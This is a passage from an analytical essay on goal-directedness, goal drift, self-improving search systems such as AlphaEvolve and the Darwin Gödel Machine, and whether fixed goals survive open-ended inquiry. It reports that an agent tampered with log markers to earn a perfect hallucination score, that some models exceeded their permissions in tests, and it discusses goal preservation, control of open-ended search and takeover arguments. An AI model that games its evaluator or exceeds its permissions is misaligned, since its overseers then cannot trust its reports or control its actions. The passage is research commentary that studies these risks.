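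Astra's results suggest that memory can replace much of a model's reasoning. On the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its developer's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning effort. At maximum effort on that harness, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. Brute-force methods do, but the foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

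Models may have been better at exploring than their low ARC-AGI-3 scores in early 2026 suggested. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games designed to follow the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored under 1% on the originals, cleared every level of the text versions. It may have struggled with the originals more because of the pictures than because it had to work out the rules. But in another of the study's games, it beat seven of eight levels when it knew the rules and only two when it had to discover them, so discovery was also hard for it.

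Developers of later models already knew the format, so they may also have trained those models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

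The newest results are from December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a developer's harness. The winner of a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

ARC Prize points out that these games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. A player who has understood a game has nothing more to learn from it, so the exploration is not open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but the designer of each game decides what counts as winning. The agent has to infer that goal, much as Häggström's stamp dealer works out what collectors want. Astra is thus good evidence that a system can explore unfamiliar situations and form suitable instrumental goals, but its scores are little evidence of whether it has a final goal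 of its own.

### Measures of goal-directedness

As with Deutsch's chess player, we can always invent a reward that fits whatever an agent did. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) limit this freedom by considering sparse rewards, which apply only to a few situations, such as reaching an exit. They call an agent goal-directed if it does nearly as well as possible on many such rewards. They tested the idea in toy environments, where they could calculate the best behaviour.

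With language models, it is easier to state the goal and see how hard the model works for it. Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from a few blocks, and may measure each block as often as it likes with an imprecise ruler. Random choices would give a tower of 60 cm, and separate tests of the agent's measuring and stacking show that it could reach 100 cm. If it builds a tower of 84 cm, its goal-directedness is (84 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 0.6. An agent that stops measuring too soon scores lower, so by this metric, exploring too little can itself be a failure to pursue the goal.

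Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks that require combining several abilities. Most were not fully goal-directed. They could do the parts of a task but didn't make full use of those abilities when working towards the larger goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that an agent kept pursuing its goal when researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it first had to achieve an instrumental goal. The agent did less well on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. A lack of ability may explain the poorer results on harder tasks, but it less easily explains the effect of the cues.

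### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent may also start out pursuing its goal and gradually stop. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tests this by giving an agent a goal, then either exposing it to competing goals or having it temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the first. It measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a neutral baseline. The second test resembles the game with keys and chests, where agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

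All the agents tested drifted more from their goals when the task was long, required them to adapt, and put them under pressure to change course. Further experiments suggested that this happened because the agents became more likely to continue patterns in the record of earlier actions as that record grew.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeats the test with newer models, which trade shares for a fictional hedge fund with the goal of maximising its profits. These agents held to the goal well, even under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted and asked to continue from there, they often adopted its drift.

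In-context learning probably explains both results. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from its prompt, so it learns the goal the same way it learns what "blick" means. Its context also includes a long record of trades that serve some other purpose, and a system that has learned to continue text will use the record as evidence about what comes next. The ability that lets the agent adapt without changing its parameters can therefore also change its goal. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its aim of maximising total reward is built into its design and can't be changed by anything it observes, although it still has to learn from experience which actions bring reward.

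An agent can also steadily pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. OpenAI then built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, and an agent that passes the test might still pursue the wrong goal within its permissions.

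Between 2025 and 2026, language-model agents became better both at exploring unfamiliar environments and at keeping to a stated goal under direct pressure. However, different teams measured the two abilities with different models, and general improvements in training could explain both gains. To find out whether one ability helps the other, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on single attempts and one on series of attempts as in LaMer, and then run the drift tests on both. The copy that learns more from its context might explore better but also drift from its goal more easily when given a misleading record.

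## Self-improving search with a fixed evaluator

Developers can also keep a goal outside the language model, in a separate program that scores the model's output. Goal drift then matters less, because work that strays from the task gets a low score and the search drops it. Since 2025, several systems have combined a fixed scoring program with a very wide search, and some also rewrite their own search code.

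### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
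2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. The system applies the changes and scores the new program. Cheap tests come first, so that hopeless programs don't use up hours of computing.
5. It stores promising programs in the database, where they can become parents.

The database borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best example of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database balances programs' scores against variety in features such as length and complexity.

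One of the problems was to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 tables. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

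AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, rather than searching for a method directly. It scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved them. The winning version took 15 successive changes, some of which added random noise to make the program explore more. This resembles meta-learning, with the evolved program as the inner loop. The scoring function also rounded each number in a proposed method to an integer or half-integer, so that an approximately correct method couldn't pass as exact.

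On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

When Novikov and colleagues removed the database, so that the model always started from the original program, results got worse on both problems they tested. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied ideas. Unlike novelty search, which gets variety by ignoring the target, this approach gets some by adding targets.

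### Who revises the score

The score stays the same during a run, but choosing it can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of the score only when they saw the results.

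Deutsch could say that the people did the creative part, because they decided what counted as success. But an expert who adds a missing constraint may only be correcting a bad description of what she wanted from the start. In that case, the objective changes between runs while her goal stays the same.

AlphaEvolve also needs a problem that a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, because many experiments in the natural sciences still need someone to carry them out. A language model can grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but the team had not optimised AlphaEvolve for this.

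### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that users give it. A more ambitious idea is a program that improves itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. For most practical changes, nobody knows how to find such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

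Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and organises its work. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. Another language model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests one general improvement. The agent makes the change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

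Modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better will also be better at improving itself. To choose parents, the system gives an agent with score α and n working offspring the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no offspring has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen next.

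The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent from the full system and from each of three reduced versions. SWE-bench tasks are real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot tasks involve several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
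| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad change became the basis for everything that followed. Always modifying the highest scorer worked better, but returning to weaker agents added another 8 to 10 points. Two of the steps that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, just as the robot has to drive away from the exit to get out of a dead end. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded those steps.

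Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of those but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of dozens of noisy scores tends to favor an agent that was lucky.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the improvements carry over to other language models. The results on SWE-bench support this, since the agent that evolved there solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But on Polyglot, with the same change of model, the evolved agent solved 36.8% of tasks, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6%. The improvements also carried over from one benchmark to another, as the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent.

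The system can keep producing new tools and ways of working, but it can't change the tasks, the tests, the language model or the rule for choosing parents. Because the set of tasks is fixed, the search can also end. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent, so the search would stop if every agent scored perfectly.

These results provide little evidence about the agents' goals. The language model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so selection changed its tools but not any goals it had learned in earlier training.

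### Gaming a fixed score

The model that suggested improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so its suggestions could have led agents to hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the agents' changes and found no sign of this.

A side experiment on hallucination went less well. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for instance to run a program's tests. The researchers scored agents on avoiding this, using code that detected false claims by looking for special markers in the logs. One modified agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

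The agent had changed the evidence that the scoring rule depended on, while the rule itself stayed the same. A fixed evaluator can therefore still reward the wrong thing if the system being scored controls the evaluator's inputs.

### Later systems and self-generated tasks

Later designs let the search change more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor in which the procedure for modifying agents can also be modified. The paper calls the result "fully open-ended", but a system could rewrite every part of its own search and still be scored by an evaluator it can't change.

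*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score may be worth modifying if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, rather than in a separate round of evolution.

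Zhang and colleagues suggest the more basic change of letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single objective. POET did this with obstacle courses, though it kept the same sort of reward for walking. The more recent OMNI-EPIC uses language models to write new tasks, including their reward functions, and to judge which tasks people would find interesting.

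The rule for choosing tasks may still be fixed, as it can be for the "teacher" program that Jiang and colleagues describe. Suppose a generator is rewarded for problems that an agent solves about half the time. It could satisfy this rule with endless multiplication problems, making the numbers a little longer each time. Using a language model to judge which problems are interesting can rule that out, but the model learned what people find interesting from human writing, so part of the open-endedness comes from people, as it does in Picbreeder.

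Self-generated tasks also make progress harder to measure. An agent that solves half its tasks in January and half its new tasks in June may have improved enormously or not at all. Researchers have to test it on a fixed set of tasks to find out.

### Persistence as the score

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) try to do without an external score. Their agents explore simulated networks of computers and write code to free up storage space, which a program could use to keep copies of itself. The system trains the next version of the agent only on runs that gained space. Dodgson and colleagues argue that this involves no reward or objective function, only the survival of behaviour that works, and that it makes gaming a proxy impossible.

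Three lineages started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different rule for choosing training data. The table shows the average percentage of available space that the agents gained in separate tests.

| Training data | First version | Best version | Thirteenth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 3.1 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Three most recent rounds | 3.4 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Three most successful rounds | 4.3 | 11.6 | 5.7 |

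All three lineages improved, but the one trained on the most successful rounds later lost most of its gains. Dodgson and colleagues think its training data mixed strategies that didn't fit together. But each rule had only one lineage, so we can't tell how much the rule mattered. All three used the same rule up to the fifth version, and by then their averages already ranged from 6.2% to 12.8%.

The agents also seemed to learn to explore. In the lineage trained on all earlier data, the share of code that ran successfully rose from 21% to 85%, but the share that worked on the first attempt rose to 55% and then fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the agents deliberately wrote failing code to get information from the error messages.

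A simpler explanation may be that the agents learned to make mistakes by imitating successful runs that contained them. The training method gives equal credit to every step of a successful run. A run in which the agent makes a mistake and then corrects it has more steps than a clean one, so it adds more training examples, including the faulty code. Researchers could test this explanation by training on equal numbers of examples from both kinds of run and checking whether the mistakes still became more common.

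As the agents improved, their strategies became less varied. New strategies appeared much more slowly than old ones disappeared. The system got better mainly by dropping strategies that didn't work, which is useful but not what people usually mean by open-ended discovery.

It also still has a fixed objective in the sense used here. The researchers chose the rule that a run counts if it gains storage, and that rule never changes. They also state in the prompt that the agent's overall goal is to discover and free up space for future backups. The agent's survival does not depend on the space it gains. Unlike an animal that destroys its habitat, an agent that makes the simulated network unusable gets a new one from the software.

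### Research without an automatic evaluator

Most research questions don't have a scoring function. Suppose an agent has to find out why a training method fails on certain tasks. It writes the code, runs the experiments and names a cause. A computer can check whether the experiments ran, but an expert has to judge whether they answer the question.

A language model could judge the reports in place of the expert, but the agent might then learn to write reports that the model rates highly instead of learning to find the cause. If agents get better at research that only experts can judge, it will be hard to attribute the improvement to a fixed evaluator, because nobody has written one down.

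### Control and creativity

Open-ended search is useful partly because its results are unpredictable, but this also makes it hard to control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) analyses this problem by distinguishing what an experimenter hopes for, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction for the agent that learned to seek red doors.

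In ordinary training, engineers try to score the result they want directly, for example by rewarding an agent for reaching a door. In open-ended search, the selection rule is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. An experimenter who wants general intelligence might select agents only for surviving and reproducing, because evolution produced intelligent animals that way.

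Agents produced by such a search may not keep pursuing what its selection rule rewards. Human reasoning spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people have also used it to question their desires and to pursue justice, art and knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues say that humans can "transcend" evolution's incentives in this way, and think that nearly everything of moral worth comes from doing so. An experimenter who imitates evolution might therefore want agents to develop goals that depart from the selection rule, whereas much safety research tries to keep an agent's goals close to the ones its designers chose.

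By removing the markers in the logs, the agent earned the highest possible score but defeated the purpose of the scoring, whereas a person who takes a vow of celibacy gives up on evolution's score altogether.

Giving up an incentive doesn't determine what replaces it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the gap between evolution's incentives and human desires also leads to obesity and drug addiction. We may approve of how humans turned out partly because we judge by the values we ended up with. If moral realism is true, intelligent agents might be more likely to reason their way to the same values, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't rely on this. They also accept that an intelligent agent could stay tied to a trivial goal rather than transcend its incentives.

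### Proposed remedies

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to find out how far people can steer an open-ended search. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies of a POET run then produced similar obstacle courses, its designers could predict at least the general kind of result. If the courses had little in common, the designers could learn little about one run by testing another.

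Researchers could also train a controller that takes an exact description of what the experimenter wants and sets the search's incentives to match. This would show whether a controller can steer the search when given a clear description. It wouldn't help the experimenter write that description, which was the hard part for AlphaEvolve's users.

People could instead select promising agents themselves and stop harmful ones, but a large search produces far more candidates than anyone can inspect. A model of human preferences could do some of the selecting, though strong selection would also favour agents that the model mistakenly rates highly, as happens with other learnt reward models.

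Another proposal is to test whether a search can find useful designs without ever trying a disastrous one. For example, a search for new ways to drive a robot might have to avoid every design that would crash the robot into a wall. To do this reliably, the search must predict which designs will crash before running them. These predictions are least accurate for unfamiliar designs, which are the ones an open-ended search is supposed to find.

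Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and didn't affect the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few confident recommendations.

As more immediate precautions, Zhang and colleagues ran each Darwin Gödel Machine agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, monitored changes to its code, and used the archive to trace where each change came from. They also warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complicated for people to understand, and cite Sheth and colleagues' *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) among the work on this danger. Even a complete record of changes would then be less useful.

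They suggest giving the system a part it can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. In the hallucination experiment, protecting the scoring code this way would not have been enough, because the agent could still have removed the markers. The protected part would also have to collect its own evidence.

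## Whether a fixed goal survives open-ended inquiry

An evaluator that a system can't modify stays fixed because engineers protect it. An agent that could rewrite any part of itself, including its goal, would have to protect the goal on its own. Many writers on AI expect that it would want to, but it is less clear that it could, because what it learns may make the goal hard to keep.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

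Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and expects almost all of them to then protect these functions from modification. Bostrom similarly lists keeping one's final goal as an instrumental goal that helps with nearly any final goal.

The reason is the one Häggström gave for his paperclip-maximiser, which judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, turn this into a general rule. If U is a rational agent's present utility function and U′ the alternative, it switches only if

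E[U | switch to U′] > E[U | keep U].

This argument assumes that the agent already has a well-defined U. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game. Omohundro's solution is to encode the weights in a utility function. But if the program has no settled weights, the inequality doesn't determine which ones it should adopt, and the weights it ends up with may depend on what it thinks about before settling them.

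The argument also assumes that the agent controls its own changes. Language-model agents that drift from their goals in long tasks don't decide to, and a developer can retrain a model regardless of the model's current goals.

Miller and colleagues consider an apparent exception. A paperclip maker measures its progress with an internal meter and discovers it can turn the meter up. By the rule above it shouldn't, since turning up the meter makes no paperclips. If it does anyway, they conclude we were wrong about its goal, which must have been a high reading all along. That may be true of some agents, but they are defining the goal after the fact, as Häggström does in his answer to Lindenfors.

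### When an agent's concepts change

An agent may want to keep its goal but no longer know what the goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. After it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its account of what exists, has changed.

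Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set in the new one. The utility function U gives a number only to states in O₀. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from new states to old ones and giving each new state x the score U(φ(x)). A new state may resemble several old ones, so φ assigns probabilities to them, and the score is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

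De Blanc chooses φ by comparing how the two models behave, ignoring the names of their states. He also defines a map from old states back to new ones. He translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. He does the same in the other direction, and for predictions of what the agent will see. He then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy.

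He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The last column of the table adds a different goal for comparison, which is to stand on the old square 2.

| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is old square 2 |
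|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives intact, but the other one doesn't quite. Old square 2 was both next to the left end and third from the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different squares. The method gives one of them a full score and the other half, although nothing in the old goal determined which should score higher.

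De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even in the corridor, his program found several solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. He mentions that an agent such as AIXI avoids the problem because its goal refers only to its own inputs, which are the same under any theory. He rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate its inputs, much as an agent scored on its camera images might.

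Some goals seem to have no good translation. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then finds out that heaven doesn't exist. If it is completely certain of this, every outcome has the same score and it has no reason to prefer any action. If it leaves even a small chance that heaven exists, its options differ in value only in that case, so it will keep pursuing its goal as if heaven were real. Many people would give up the goal after such a discovery.

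### Whether science requires changeable values

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, observes that most people get through large changes in their view of the world. He thinks they can because nobody has a single utility function. A person fetching coffee in the morning has different concerns from the same person walking across campus in the evening, and reacts differently to a new idea. Some of these reactions lead nowhere and others work out, and afterward the person can still function but has slightly different values.

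Gillis infers that if this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind capable of science must have changeable values. He argues that an AI would need to do pioneering science to take over the world rapidly, such as working out how proteins fold or modelling human minds. It would therefore have drifted away from its goal of making paperclips before it became a threat, while an AI that kept this goal would understand us too poorly to stop us from destroying it. He admits that this offers little reassurance, since an AI could drift to some other alien goal and then destroy us.

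The inference fails if an agent can get through a crisis another way, and de Blanc's corridor agent did, at least in a very simple world. An agent that wants paperclips may not even need to match the states in its old theory to those in the new one. It could keep its old test for a paperclip, roughly a piece of bent wire that holds sheets of paper together, and use the new physics to work out which arrangements of matter pass. Physics students do something similar when they learn that the world is nothing like what they had supposed but keep the same taste in art.

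But someone who stops believing in God may reorganise their whole life. This seems to be because they no longer think the God they were trying to please exists, whereas quantum mechanics explains wires and paintings without ruling out their existence. Gillis's inference is more plausible for goals that depend on a mistaken belief.

Some of his examples have also held up better than others. Programs trained on a fixed objective, without changeable values, have since learned to predict the shapes of proteins very accurately. But these programs are narrow and didn't have to revise their picture of the world to do it.

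A weaker version of his conclusion is harder to dismiss. If every change of theory leaves a few cases like the middle square of the corridor, and the agent settles each one somehow, its goal could end up far from where it started. The agent could limit this by always translating from its original goal instead of the latest version. But after many changes, the original theory may be too unlike the current one for any translation to work well.

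### The obliqueness thesis

Proponents of the obliqueness thesis believe that this kind of change is normal. On their view, becoming more intelligent changes an agent's goals but doesn't determine where they end up. They reject both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to make than the goal requires, and the opposite view, on which all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. If intelligence and goals were drawn as two directions on a graph, they would be at right angles under strong orthogonality, along the same line under convergence, and at an oblique angle under the obliqueness thesis.

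The argument from concepts is that agents state goals in terms of an ontology, and more intelligent agents have different ontologies, so a goal has to be translated when an agent's ontology changes. Translation is easy if the new theory agrees with the old one and adds detail, but this has seldom happened in physics. Where the theories conflict, the agent has to distort something. De Blanc's method picks the smallest distortion, but someone has to decide how to measure distortion, and that decision looks more like a preference than a requirement of reason.

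Intelligence also affects which preferences an agent can have, because making preferences coherent takes some intelligence. An agent that prefers chess to checkers, checkers to Go, and Go to chess will pay a little for each swap and end up with the game it started with and less money. An intelligent agent would notice this and correct its preferences, while a simple agent can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world. But this argument concerns the consistency of preferences more than their content, and an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can become more consistent while keeping that goal.

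Proponents also doubt that we can separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair and can choose between bet A, worth 3 to it on heads, and bet B, worth 2 on tails. The bets have expected utilities of 1.5 and 1. A second agent thinks heads has a probability of 2/3, but values anything it wins on heads half as much. For this agent the bets are worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 and 1/3 × 2 = 0.67. The two agents will rank every bet on this coin the same way, so an observer can't tell from their choices which one has the unusual belief and which the unusual values. This is less of a problem for a designer who writes the utility function and the beliefs as separate parts.

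Proponents of the view that an agent's beliefs and values may not be separable point to logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Some of these statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms. The algorithm keeps revising its probabilities for them to fit its other beliefs, but different versions of it can settle on different probabilities. If an agent's values were like these probabilities, thinking would change them without leading every agent to the same values.

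This analogy doesn't prove that every intelligent agent must work this way. Few people have worked on translating goals, so the lack of a satisfactory method doesn't show that none exists. Critics point out that someone who already had a good theory of the world could define a goal in its terms, and an agent with that goal would have much less to translate. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that such agents be possible, would then stand. Informal guesses at how far goals are from converging range from 3 to 60 degrees off the diagonal, but nobody has said how to measure the angle.

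### Selection for intelligence

Some followers of the philosopher Nick Land think that goals converge on intelligence itself. In a version of the argument debated in 2026, competition drives this convergence. Agents with almost any goal have reason to gain resources and become more capable. An agent that does so to make paperclips must also preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes, and keep checking its plans against that concept. An agent that values greater intelligence for its own sake can skip this work, so it outcompetes the first in the long run.

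How much this matters depends on how much slower the paperclip agent grows and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose the two agents start at the same size, and the agent that values intelligence grows by 10% a year while the paperclip agent grows by 9%. The first would be about 10% larger after ten years and about 2.5 times as large after a hundred. If growth continued forever, the paperclip agent's share would shrink to almost nothing. But the difference in growth rates may be much smaller than one percentage point. The agents would mostly do the same things while gathering resources and doing science, and the paperclip agent could put off deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until it was ready to make them.

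Supporters of the argument accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible, that an agent devoted to intelligence might have no regard for people, and that a powerful but unreflective system could do enormous damage. They also concede that one system with a trivial goal might gain a decisive advantage early and prevent any further competition. They reply that staying in control would still be hard, as it was for the British Empire, which declined despite having few rivals at its height. The winner would have to repair itself, keep its own descendants in line and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which reward intelligence.

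Critics answer that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that nobody who accepts it thinks competition makes every goal equally likely. They add that selection may not have enough time to remove a goal, and that holding on to power may be easier than the history of empires suggests. They respond to the claim that an intelligent agent would see its goal as a mere accident of training by pointing out that people know evolution gave them their love of their children and don't love them less for it.

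Valuing intelligence also may not avoid the translation problem. A mind can become more intelligent in many ways, such as by learning new branches of mathematics or getting better at predicting people, and its idea of intelligence may change as it does. If the idea stayed the same, the winner would be a very curious agent with one fixed goal. The argument would then show which fixed goal survives competition, but it wouldn't support the claim that an inquiring mind can't have one.

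### Strategic reasons to change a goal

An agent that understands its goal perfectly might still decide to replace it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its utility function if the change serves its present one. Acting as if it had another goal may not be enough, they argue, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. They therefore expect such a change usually to require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe what it wants.

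Suppose a paperclip maker needs Alice's help, which would bring it 10 paperclips, and promises her a reward that would use up 3. Once she has helped, rewarding her would only lose it paperclips. Alice foresees this and refuses, so it gets nothing. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, Alice knows it will keep its promise. She helps, and it ends up with 7 paperclips. The change therefore serves its original goal.

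A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that wants thumbtacks and no paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace allows may outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Both agree, so the former paperclip maker now aims for a world without paperclips.

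The agent could have prevented this by adding a rule to its new goal that it would accept later changes only if they also served its original goal. But its partner wants to be sure that later changes won't erase the agent's concern for thumbtacks, so a rule that favours the original goal may make the agent harder to trust.

Miller and colleagues also describe an environment where many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and can't survive with even a slight disadvantage. Each agent gains by giving a bit more weight to whatever makes it a better ally or a more frightening enemy, and so a bit less to its original goal. Eventually they might all have nearly the same utility function. In the Landian argument, agents with fixed goals lose to others, but here they survive by giving up most of their original goals.

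Miller and colleagues call this convergence only a possibility, since the agents might agree to limit how much they change, or the best goal for each might depend on the others' goals. An agent far more powerful than all the others would have little reason to change. An agent that could bind itself with an enforceable contract would also have less reason to change, because Alice needs to know only that it will pay, whatever it wants.

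### Values without a single utility function

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a flexible intelligence could have a single fixed utility function. Living things have to maintain themselves, and evolution has given them many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls these vicarious selectors, because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and curiosity work similarly, and no part of the animal adds them up into one number.

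Heylighen thinks these mechanisms also help an animal select what is worth thinking about. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than anyone could examine, and the real world has far more possibilities. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from rust to nesting birds, and how its remedies might interfere with one another. Researchers call this the frame problem, and Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could maximise a realistic utility function.

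He is right about exhaustive search, but an agent can have a fixed goal without searching exhaustively. Deutsch's chess engines ignore nearly all of those sequences, and their goal is always to win. A paperclip agent could likewise use caution and curiosity to decide what to attend to, and adjust them when they stopped producing paperclips. In an open world, though, the agent might need years to find out whether these habits had led to more paperclips. Until then, the habits would determine much of what it did, and the goal would have less influence than the word "maximiser" suggests.

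Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. On this view, a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose using people as raw material, because that isn't a plausible response to such a request in the texts it learned from. Further training can weaken this protection. GPT-5.6 Sol also learned from human writing, yet it often exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's test when run without its usual safeguards. Even if every existing model combined intelligence with decent values, an intelligent model with other values might still be possible.

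### A fixed objective with unknown content

Inquiry is less of a threat to a goal that includes finding out what the goal requires. The agent that had to learn which things people call paperclips had a goal of this kind.

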